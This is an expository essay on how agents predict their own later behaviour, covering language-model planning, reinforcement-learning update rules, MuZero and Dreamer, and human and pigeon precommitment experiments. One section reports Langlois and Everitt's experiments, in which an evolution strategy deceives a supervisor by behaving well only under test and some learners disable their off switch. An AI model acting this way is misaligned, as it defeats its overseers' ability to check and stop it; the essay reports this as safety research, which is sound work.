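Suppose a robot moves one metre per step towards a dock, and its commands take effect two steps after they are sent. If it keeps sending "forward" until its sensors show that it has reached the dock, the two commands still pending will carry it two metres too far. If it includes pending commands in its state, it can stop sending them when it is two metres away. It must therefore represent what it is about to do, even though it can no longer change it. This is consistent even with the strong crowding-out thesis, because a pending action is not one of the robot's options.

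### Language-model agents that plan first

Designers of language-model agents must also decide how much to fix in advance. In ReAct, the most common design, the model decides one step at a time. It writes down a thought before each action, as *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains. A plan-and-execute agent first divides the task into subtasks, then usually works through each as a ReAct agent would. Its list of subtasks is fixed, but its individual actions still depend on what it finds.

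According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a ReAct agent can change direction after any result, but it may get stuck in a loop, and the model has to reprocess the whole history at every step. Planning first takes less computation and allows independent subtasks to run at the same time. But if an early step fails, the rest of the plan may be useless and the agent has to make another. The guide recommends ReAct for unfamiliar environments and planning first for well-defined tasks. It also recommends combining the two, with the agent planning in outline and using ReAct within each step.

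A plan in ordinary language can be closed-loop. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reproduces the plan of an agent that had to put two pillows on a sofa. The first steps are to look for a pillow, then go to "that location" and take it. Where the agent goes depends on what it sees, so the plan is a simple closed-loop policy, whether or not the agent keeps to it. An agent planning this way could write "enter the room, see which door the light shows, and open it", and would have no reason to take the 6.

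Comparisons of the two designs have given mixed results. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that prompting a model to make and follow an overall plan beat ReAct by 12.76 per cent on agent tasks, with no extra training for either. *HiPER* (2026) compared them on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, telling the model to plan first lowered its success rate from 8.3 to 2.9 per cent, possibly because the model was poor at following instructions. After reinforcement learning, planning first improved results by 13.1 per cent with one training method and 4.4 per cent with another.

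*PilotRL* also tested a planner and an executor that learned separately, and they did 5.63 per cent worse than a single model that learned both jobs together. A planner that learns alongside its executor can adapt its plans to what the executor tends to do, which would be a form of implicit self-prediction. The experiment doesn't establish that this caused the difference, since a shared model may have other advantages.

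Both papers propose their own planning methods, and the model in *HiPER* is far smaller than those in commercial agents. Their comparisons also don't show whether the agents that planned first considered what they would learn or just benefited from having a list to follow. For an agent that repairs software, running a failing test before choosing a patch is like entering the room with the light. As with Phil's opinion poll, the test is worth the time only if the result will affect the choice.

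## What reinforcement learners assume about their own later behaviour

Many reinforcement learners adapt to their own habits without representing them, as does a planner that learns together with its executor. They keep a value function, a table or neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, or from each action in it. That reward depends on the agent's policy, so every value function depends on an assumption about how the agent will behave later. The learning rule determines this assumption, and the value function stores only the resulting estimates.

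### Two ways to fill in the next action

Suppose an agent in situation *s* takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′. It then adjusts Q(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward that follows from taking *a* in *s*. Two well-known rules for doing this differ in one term:

Sarsa: Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Q-learning: Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max over *b* of Q(*s*′, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

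The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent uses the highest estimate for any action in *s*′, whichever action it takes next.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned that pressing on from the dock is worth 4 and recharging is worth 8, and it currently values going south at 5.2. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1. If the robot goes south and presses on, Sarsa lowers the estimate by 0.1 × (5.2 − 4) = 0.12. If it recharges, Sarsa raises the estimate by 0.1 × (8 − 5.2) = 0.28. The robot presses on in seven trips out of ten, and 7 × 0.12 = 3 × 0.28, so the estimate stays around 5.2 and the robot goes north, which is worth 6.

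Under Q-learning, every trip moves the estimated value of going south towards 8. The robot goes south, presses on as often as before and averages 5.2. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive chooser makes the same mistake. More experience won't correct it, because when the robot presses on and its battery runs out, Q-learning lowers its estimate for pressing on but still bases the value of going south on the best act at the dock.

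Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa, averages the estimated values of all the actions the agent might take next, weighted by their probabilities under its policy. Self-AIXI calculates the same kind of average but has to learn the probabilities by observing its own actions.

### Walking beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows how the difference can reduce an agent's reward. An agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of -1, while stepping off the cliff earns -100 and puts the agent back at the start. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but 10 per cent of the time it picks one of the four directions at random to keep exploring.

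The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. Q-learning finds this path because it estimates the value of each action as if the agent will always take the best action from the next square onwards. But at each step along the edge, a random action sends the agent over with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025. If the agent takes one action on each of the ten squares beside the cliff, it falls on 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent, of its attempts to cross. It therefore falls about 0.29 times, and loses about 29 points, for each time it reaches the goal.

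Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid because its estimates for the squares along the edge include the falls caused by its own random steps. The detour adds only a few moves, so Sarsa collects more reward than Q-learning while both keep exploring.

Neither agent represents the fact that it sometimes moves at random. Those moves still affect Sarsa's estimates, and this is enough to produce a sensible plan, which is good evidence that implicit self-prediction can work. Like the running-average robot, Sarsa has trouble when its behaviour changes. Once the random steps stop, the Q-learner walks safely along the edge, while the Sarsa learner still takes the detour. If the random steps fade out gradually during learning, both agents end up on the shortest path.

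### A false assumption that does no harm

An agent that uses its estimates to choose better actions also makes them out of date, because they describe how it used to behave. The policy improvement theorem shows why this can be harmless. Let v_π(*s*) be the value of situation *s* under the old policy π, and let q_π(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* once in *s* and then following π. Let π′ be a new policy. The theorem is

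if q_π(*s*, π′(*s*)) ≥ v_π(*s*) in every *s*, then v_π′(*s*) ≥ v_π(*s*) in every *s*

The proof replaces the old policy one step at a time:

1. Taking the new action now and then following the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout.
2. The same is true in whatever situation comes next, so taking the new action there as well can't lower the total.
3. Repeating this at every later step gives the new policy, which is therefore at least as good as the old one.

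The theorem explains why an agent that uses rollout does at least as well as its base policy, even though it wrongly assumes at each step that it will follow that policy afterwards. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid of 16 squares that has exits in two opposite corners. An agent that moves at random needs between 14 and 22 moves on average to get out, depending on where it starts. Suppose it instead picks the best move at each step on the assumption that it will move at random afterwards. Starting in either of the other two corners, it expects to need 21 moves but needs only 3.

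The agent can then work out the value of its new policy and improve on that. In a finite problem with an accurate model, repeating these two steps eventually produces a policy that no single change improves, which means it is optimal. By then, improving the policy has also made the agent's assumption about its later behaviour accurate, though it didn't need to be accurate at the start.

The guarantee holds only if the agent assumes a policy it could follow. The agent on the grid could always have kept moving at random, so it would do at least as well as it forecast. The Q-learner beside the cliff assumed it would act more steadily than it could while exploring, so it could do worse than it forecast. An agent that overestimates how well it will act later can therefore end up worse off than if it had never tried to improve.

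### Programs that search with their own habits

Rollout methods apply this one-step improvement while the agent is acting. In 1990, Bruce Abramson evaluated positions in two-player games by simulating games in which both sides moved at random. Monte Carlo tree search refines the idea by simulating many continuations from the current position and recording the results. Near the current position, where it has earlier results to use, it favours simulated moves that have done well but still tries others. Further ahead, it uses a crude fixed policy. This method helped raise Go programs from weak amateur level in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015, although their simulated later moves were much worse than the moves they would actually have played.

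MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, replaced the crude policy with a learned one. Its neural network assigns a value to each imagined position and a probability to each possible move. The search uses these probabilities to decide which moves to examine first. If 60 of 100 simulated continuations then begin with the same move, training shifts the network's probability for that move towards 0.6. The network thus learns to predict what its own search will favour, both for the current move and for later ones.

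The forecast for the current move is close to an option-credence, and MuZero uses it as Rabinowicz suggested, to decide which options to consider at length. The search favours moves with a high forecast probability, but this effect shrinks as it examines a move more often, so the choice depends increasingly on the estimated values.

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues first described in the same period, learns by practising in its own model. One network, the actor, chooses actions in short imagined sequences, and a second network estimates the value of what follows if the actor goes on choosing. Each action depends on the imagined situation, so Dreamer learns a closed-loop policy. If the actor has learned to open the door that the light indicates, the second network will estimate the value of entering the room at 10, not 5.

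MuZero and Dreamer differ in how much they use self-prediction. MuZero explicitly represents how probable its later moves are. These learned probabilities reduce the amount of search it needs, as Self-AIXI's forecasts do, but MuZero also relies on value estimates that reflect its past play. Dreamer samples its later actions from the policy it is training, so it has no separate forecast that could differ from that policy.

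Hafner and two colleagues described a larger successor to Dreamer in 2025. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists another type of world model, which predicts future observations and actions together, and notes that such work makes the distinction between predicting the world and generating actions less clear. The self-delusions that Ortega and colleagues described can also occur in these joint models.

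### When something alters the agent's actions

The routine that makes the delivery robot press on can make it do something other than what it chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied such cases in general, including those where a supervisor may override an agent or damage may stop it from moving as it intends. They found that the effect on learning depends on which later action the learning rule uses.

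Their main experiment gives an agent a choice between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In simulation, it gets 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In reality, it gets 2 and 3 respectively. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, for a reward of −3. To ensure exploration, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose 10 per cent of the time.

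Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually performs. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations on a whole policy and favours those that earn the most reward. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Place it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
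|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behave as if no supervisor existed. Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid entering reality because doing so ends badly. It doesn't learn to gain the supervisor's trust in reality by behaving well in simulation, although completing the task in both places would earn an average of 1.8. Only the evolution strategy adapts fully, and it does so by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt therefore think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious.

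Empirical Sarsa treats current and later actions differently, much as Levi does. It allows for alterations to its later actions, but evaluates its current action as if it were sure to perform it. This can leave it with no stable policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the environment replaces one particular action only if the agent is sure to choose it, so no policy is best according to its own value estimates. Bob, who does the opposite of what he hears he will do, had the same problem.

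Allowing for altered actions is not always desirable. In another test, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. In a third test, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoid the whisky but disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink the whisky but leave the switch alone.

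A designer can sometimes get the better result in both tests by changing what the agent records. If, after drinking, the agent records the move it chose instead of the move it made, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change to the agent's move depends on its policy in its present situation. It wouldn't help with a supervisor who examines what the policy would do in other situations.

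### Whether a capable agent must contain a model of itself

Q-learning and Sarsa don't require a model of the environment, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve enough different goals must have learned one. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the transition probabilities are fixed. The goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", and either-or combinations of such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

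Suppose such an agent is a robot whose battery lasts 60 per cent of the time when it presses on from the dock, and someone recharges it after every trip. An investigator who doesn't know this figure can recover it from the robot's choices:

1. She gives the robot a choice between two goals: press on ten times and have the battery last *at most* five times, or press on ten times and have it last *more than* five times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them.
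2. The second goal has a 63 per cent chance of success, so a robot that chooses well picks that one.
3. She changes five to six. "At most six" now has a 62 per cent chance, so the robot switches to the first goal.
4. The switch occurs at six out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.6.

Longer sequences give finer estimates. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

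|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

With *P* = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.073 for goals of 101 steps and 0.023 for goals of 1,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that violated the theorem's main assumption by failing completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

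Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent can't fully observe. For random agents, he requires δ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the investigator's two goals, then pursued the chosen one as well as possible, would always have at least half the best chance of success, and the investigator would learn nothing from its choices. He also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

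The world model that Richens and colleagues recover from a capable agent's policy gives the probability of the next state for a given state and action. It doesn't predict which action the agent will choose, so the result doesn't establish that the agent has a model of itself. The agent still has what it needs to forecast its own course, because it could run its policy on imagined situations and use the world model to predict what follows. But Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

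The theorem also applies most strongly to agents that have little need to predict themselves. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, so a value estimate that assumes the best later behaviour will be nearly right. But if someone told the delivery robot to recharge at the dock and it still pressed on seven times out of ten, δ would be at least 0.7, which is too high for Cifuentes's result about agents that act at random to apply. An agent with such habits can lose a great deal by ignoring its own later behaviour, and these theorems don't show that it will have learned to predict that behaviour.

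## Precommitment and self-binding in people and animals

The delivery robot can avoid a bad choice at the dock by going north. An agent can also precommit by removing or penalising the bad option in advance. For example, someone who expects to spend her savings can lock them in an account until December. Economists have often taken precommitment as a sign of self-prediction, because giving up an option seems pointless unless one expects to misuse it. But pigeons also precommit, and people who precommit often turn out to have misjudged themselves.

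### Why preferences reverse

Strotz proved that plans always survive reconsideration only if each unit of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, argues that people and animals discount differently, with value falling along a hyperbola:

V = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose a woman can have $30 on Friday or $75 on Sunday, and her *k* is 1 per day. This makes her far more impatient about money than most people, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

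| Day | Value of $30 on Friday | Value of $75 on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 10.71 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 15 |
| Thursday | 15 | 18.75 |
| Friday | 30 | 25 |

A person may prefer a later $75 to an earlier $30 all week, then take the $30 once it is available immediately, even though only the time left until each reward has changed.

If she foresees this on Monday, she should pay up to 4.71 to remove Friday's $30 option, because removing it raises the value of her week from 6 to 10.71. If she expects to wait for the $75, removing the option is worth nothing to her. In general, she should pay up to 4.71*q*, where *q* is her credence that she will give in. A naive chooser sets *q* at zero and pays nothing, so willingness to pay looks like evidence of self-prediction.

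### Pigeons that commit themselves

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green tested pigeons in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972). When the birds could have a little grain immediately or more grain after four seconds, they took the smaller amount. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. Pecking the first led, after a wait, to the same two options, while pecking the second led, after an equal wait, only to the larger amount. The birds chose the first key when the wait was short, and then took the small reward, but chose the second key when the wait was long.

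In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, a pigeon got a small reward at once if it pecked a red key and a larger, later one if it didn't. Pecking a green key beforehand kept the red key from appearing and had no other effect. Ainslie's *Annotated Bibliography* records that only a minority of the birds learned to peck the green key, but they learned it robustly.

These results imply that the birds' preferences reversed. *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) tested this directly with six pigeons. The birds chose between a shorter period of access to grain and a longer one that always came four seconds later. As the delay before the earlier reward rose from 0 to 12 seconds, all six switched to the longer period. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so choosing the shorter period didn't bring the next trial sooner.

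Ainslie allows that the pigeons that pecked the green key had a kind of foresight, spanning a few seconds, but not self-awareness. They didn't need to know why pecking it worked. A pigeon can learn what usually follows each key, much as the running-average robot learned what usually followed each corridor. If the woman in the example faced the same choice every week and learned this way, she would come to value "leave the choice open" at 6 and "remove the $30" at 10.71. The 6 would reflect her habit of giving in, so this is implicit self-prediction.

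Not every learner that discounts hyperbolically will precommit, however. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) examined four models of hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning and found that three could not. This is because such learners usually pass values back one situation at a time, and discounting starts again at each step. If waiting is worth 25 on Friday and giving in is worth 30, a learner on Monday divides both values by 5 to account for the four-day delay. It gets 5 and 6, so it still prefers giving in and does not precommit.

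The model that succeeded consists of many learners working in parallel. Each discounts exponentially at its own rate and keeps its own estimates, and the agent acts on the average, which is close to a hyperbola. Two learners are enough to show the effect. Suppose that for each day of delay, a patient one keeps 80 per cent of a reward's value and an impatient one keeps 10 per cent:

| | $30, seen on Friday | $75, seen on Friday | $30, seen on Monday | $75, seen on Monday |
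|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient learner | 30 | 48 | 12.3 | 19.7 |
| Impatient learner | 30 | 0.75 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Average | 30 | 24.4 | 6.1 | 9.8 |

On Monday the impatient learner assigns almost no value to either reward, so the patient learner's values determine the choice, and the agent removes the $30. On Friday the impatient learner's values shift the agent's preference to the $30, although neither learner's own preference has changed.

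Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe a second possibility, in which a deliberative part of the brain predicts what an impulsive part will do and keeps the temptation out of its reach. That would be explicit self-prediction. They think nobody knows how far precommitment depends on this kind of insight. The pigeon experiments show that precommitment doesn't always require it, but the birds had many trials in which to learn. Someone who locks up her savings for the first time has no experience with locked accounts, so she must be relying on something else, such as a forecast or a friend's advice.

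A commitment can discourage a tempting choice without ruling it out. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a situation in which taking the smaller, earlier reward would bring a punishment. They occasionally took that reward anyway, which left them worse off than if they had never committed themselves. People who bind themselves with penalties run the same risk.

### Deadlines, locked accounts and deposits

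People often precommit informally. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the example of a student who goes to the library to start a term paper because friends and television would tempt her at home. Experiments on precommitment usually offer people a more formal way to bind themselves.

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let one class of professionals at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for each day late. The students could have kept the most freedom by setting all three deadlines for the last day, without penalty, but only about a quarter did. A second class, given evenly spaced deadlines, got grades about three points higher. In a separate proofreading experiment, people with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came next, and those with a single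 final deadline found the fewest. People therefore seemed to know that they would put things off, but not how best to prevent it. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2020), Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman found that students also wanted deadlines, but that the deadlines didn't make them more likely to finish.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients an account that stayed locked until a date or a savings target that the client chose. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 per cent of the clients opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer, including those who declined it, than in a control group. Women whose survey answers showed a preference reversal were more likely to accept, which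 suggests that some of them knew about the reversal.

Fewer people accept a commitment when failure costs them money. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a deposit account whose balance they would forfeit unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and a surprise test at twelve months found a similar difference. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with simple rewards in an American trial. About 90 per cent of smokers accepted the rewards, but only 14 per cent accepted a programme that required a deposit. More people therefore quit under the rewards, although deposits worked better among those willing to accept either.

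If a smoker refuses to put down a deposit that she would lose if she didn't quit, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether her reason is naive or sophisticated. She might naively expect to quit without the deposit, or she might have the sophisticated reason that she expects to fail even with it and lose the money.

*Restricting Temptations* (2013) compared precommitment with willpower in the laboratory, using the same rewards and delays for both. In both studies, participants got the larger, later reward more often when they could rule out the smaller one in advance than when they had to resist it while they waited. The people who gave in most often when relying on willpower benefited most from precommitment. This fits a prediction of Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model, in which the most impulsive agents have the strongest preference for precommitment if there is enough time between committing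 and choosing.

### A penalty that is too small

Someone who knows she has a problem but underestimates it can end up worse off than someone who doesn't know at all. On Friday, the woman in the example will value Sunday's $75 at $25, so she needs a penalty of more than $5 for taking the $30 to make herself wait. Suppose that on Monday she thinks she will value the $75 at $28. She then expects any penalty above $2 to be enough and sets one of $3. On Friday, the $30 less the penalty is $27, which is still more than $25, so she takes it and pays the penalty. A naive chooser would have set no penalty and kept the whole $30, while a sophisticated one would have set a penalty of $6 and waited for the $75.

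*When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment that offered low-income savers an account with regular instalments, for which they chose both the savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The accounts raised average bank savings substantially, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. The paper suggests that these clients chose penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems.

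### Whether demand for commitment shows self-awareness

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) doubted that accepting a commitment shows even partial awareness of a self-control problem. They listed 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts, then tested 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she visited the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second option never pays more than the first, so the usual explanation for choosing it is that she expects it to make her exercise.

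The members also faced the opposite choice, between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went *fewer* than that number of times.

| Number of visits in four weeks | Chose the contract to reach it |
|---|---|
| 8 | 64% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 16 | 32% |

Between 27 and 34 per cent of gym members took the contracts to go less often, though few members need help to do that. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. They found no sign that members had confused the two kinds of contract or stopped paying attention. They attribute the result to errors in valuing unfamiliar contracts, which lead some people to accept offers that don't benefit them.

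A second test gave some members information about their past attendance and told them, truthfully, that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This reduced demand for commitment contracts, although it should have increased demand if demand came from self-awareness. The reduction makes sense if a contract is risky. Suppose a contract would bring a member extra exercise worth $30 to her, but she would lose $80 if she missed the target. If she thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the target, her expected loss is 0.2 × $80 = $16, so the contract looks worthwhile. If the information lowers her estimate to 50 per cent, the expected loss is $40 and she should refuse.

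To measure awareness without contracts, Carrera and colleagues asked members what they would pay for a higher reward per visit. Someone who expects to go eight times, and is content with that, should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she values it at $10, she would probably pay the other $2 because she wants the reward to make her go more often. By this measure, members valued each extra future visit at $1.78 to $3.00 on average, so they had some awareness. But members who showed more awareness were no more likely to accept a contract.

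Carrera and colleagues then estimated β, the weight that O'Donoghue and Rabin's model gives to everything after the present. Members behaved as if it was 0.55 but expected to behave as if it was 0.84. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin's measure of awareness divides the bias people expect by the bias they have:

(1 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.36

A fully naive chooser would score 0 and a fully sophisticated one 1. Giving members the information raised the score from 0.30 to 0.49.

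Members randomly assigned the incentive to go at least 12 times made 3.51 more visits. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who chose contracts were worse off by an average of between $7.91 and $18.69, depending on the target. Many missed the target and forfeited the $80. Others put off going until late in the month, then went more often than was sensible to avoid the penalty. A payment for every visit would have produced the same increase more efficiently. Carrera and colleagues caution that other contracts, in other areas of life, may do better. Their results don't overturn the savings experiment, where the women with preference reversals were more likely to sign up, but they mean that a high take-up rate alone can't establish self-knowledge.

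### Forecasts compared with behaviour

A more direct test is to ask people what they will do and then watch them. The gym members overestimated their attendance on average, though those who forecast more visits tended to make more.

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier had found signs of the same error in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), using records of 7,752 members of American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract costing over $70 paid more than $17 a visit on average, though they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. They also typically went on paying for more than two months after their last visit before cancelling. A sophisticated member might have chosen the monthly fee on purpose, since it makes each further visit free, but that wouldn't explain the delay in cancelling.

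In Augenblick and Rabin's study, *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), students transcribed blurry foreign letters for pay. They chose how many tasks to do on a given day, both in advance and on the day itself, and earned a bonus for predicting their later choices correctly. They agreed to less work when it was immediate, with an estimated β of about 0.83, where 1 means no present bias. Their predictions implied a β close to 1, which suggests they were almost unaware of the bias.

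People predicted their own behaviour more accurately in two other studies. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tracked smartphone use by about 2,000 Americans. Participants underestimated their later use only slightly. When they could set limits on their own apps, with no reward for doing so, they cut their use by about 16 per cent. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott and three colleagues asked payday borrowers how likely they were to borrow again soon. The average answer was 70 per cent, and 74 per cent borrowed again. The most experienced borrowers made the most accurate predictions.

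Experience can't be the whole explanation, because gym members also have a record of their past behavior. In the first wave of their experiment, Carrera and colleagues showed members only their own past attendance, which hardly changed their forecasts. The forecasts fell in later waves, when members also learned that people at their gym tended to be too optimistic. Perhaps a member can explain away her own bad month more easily than a pattern across the whole gym. Vavova thinks a runner should not treat her record like the odds in a lottery, but these members seem to have given their own records almost no weight.

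### If-then plans

People can also bind themselves without a bank or contract. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies implementation intentions, plans of the form "if I meet situation X, I will do Y". For example, a runner might decide that if it is raining when she gets home on Tuesday, she will use the treadmill, rather than just resolve to exercise more. The situation is then meant to prompt the act with little further thought. This works rather like belief-desire-intention software, which performs a stored intention when it falls due.

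Making such a plan requires some prediction, mainly of the situation. The runner has to foresee that it may rain and that rain might put her off. She doesn't need a credence about whether she will use the treadmill.

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people achieved their goals. At that size, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 per cent of people without one. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer reviewed 642 tests in *The When and How of Planning* (2024) and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. At 0.27, the average planner does better than about 61 per cent of non-planners.

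Effects in everyday settings can be smaller still. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) found that asking employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018) found that asking gym members to plan their visits had no effect on attendance. A plan that only prompts people at the right moment can help with a single vaccination visit, which is easy to forget. It may not help people who skip the gym, since they have often remembered it and decided not to go.

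### Today's choice as evidence about later ones

Ainslie's account of willpower relies far more on self-prediction. It starts from a feature of hyperbolic discounting, which is that people become more patient when they choose for a whole series of occasions at once. Suppose the woman gets the same choice on five Fridays in a row. Judged on the first Friday, with the $30 in front of her, the two series are worth

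$30 every Friday: 30 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/15 + 1/22 + 1/29) ≈ 38.1

$75 every Sunday: 75 × (1/3 + 1/10 + 1/17 + 1/24 + 1/31) ≈ 42.5

She would take the $30 if this Friday were the only one, but she would rather wait every week than give in every week.

In an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello that Ainslie cites, students chose between a smaller amount of money or pizza now and a larger amount a week later. They took the smaller amount much more often when they decided separately each week than when they decided for all five weeks at the start. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water showed the same pattern, so making several choices at once increases patience even in animals that presumably have no ideas about their own character.

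Nobody binds the woman to either series, so she can take the $30 today and wait on the other four occasions. She prefers this to both series, since it is worth 30 + 17.5 = 47.5. This is the familiar thought that one lapse won't matter. On Ainslie's account, she resists it because she sees today's choice as a test case. If she gives in now, she will expect to give in next week too, and will lose her hope of the larger series. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because the forecast feeds back into the choice it is based on. He thinks a dieter who refuses a piece of chocolate is protecting her expectation of keeping to the diet, since one piece would make no detectable difference to her weight.

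The example shows how strong the connection between the choices has to be. Waiting today costs her 30 − 25 = 5. Waiting on all four later occasions, instead of giving in on all four, is worth about 9.3 more to her now. Let *p* be her credence that she will wait on each later occasion if she waits today, and *r* the same credence if she gives in today. She should wait today only if

(*p* − *r*) × 9.3 > 5

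so today's choice has to change her credence by more than 54 percentage points. If she is 90 per cent confident of later restraint after waiting and 10 per cent confident after giving in, she will wait. Now suppose that several lapses have taught her that one good Friday proves little, and *p* falls to 0.4. The stake shrinks to 0.3 × 9.3 = 2.8, and she takes the $30. Her lower forecast may be perfectly accurate, but it also helps to make itself true. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated film-goer did badly for a similar reason.

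The crowding-out thesis allows this reasoning, because *p* and *r* are conditional on today's choice. Causal decision theorists may still object that if her character is already fixed and today's choice only reveals it, giving in today doesn't change what she will do next week, just as defecting doesn't change what a twin will do. Ainslie can answer that today's choice does have an effect, because next Friday she will remember it, and her confidence then will help determine whether waiting seems worthwhile.

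The evidence for this part of the account is much weaker than the evidence for bundling. Kirby and Guastello suggested to some students that each weekly choice predicted the later ones, and this made the students moderately more patient. But Ainslie concedes that the central claim "does not lend itself to experimental test", and he relies largely on thought experiments and common experience.

Bulley and Schacter (2021), in *Increasing resolution in the mechanisms of resolve*, object that Ainslie's account is too flexible. Ainslie has allowed that the self-prediction may be an explicit rule, a vague awareness or an implicit contract. Suppose careful interviews found that people turn down chocolate because they think even one piece is too harmful, without any thought of what they will do tomorrow. Ainslie could still say they were unknowingly bargaining with their later selves, so it is hard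 to see what finding would count against the account.

Bulley and Schacter suggest ways to make the account testable. People may predict their later conduct by imagining future temptations, using memories of past lapses. If so, resolve should involve the network of brain areas that people use both to remember and to imagine events. People with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble imagining the future, should find it hard to form a new resolution. They might have less trouble keeping a good habit they already had, because after enough successes a person may only need to know her rule, without picturing what would happen if she broke it.

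## What language models represent of their own later behaviour

Bulley and Schacter proposed testing Ainslie's account of willpower by looking for self-prediction in the brain. Researchers can examine a language model much more directly, because they can record every number it computes and change any of them to see what happens. They can also ask the model what it will do and compare its answer with what it does.

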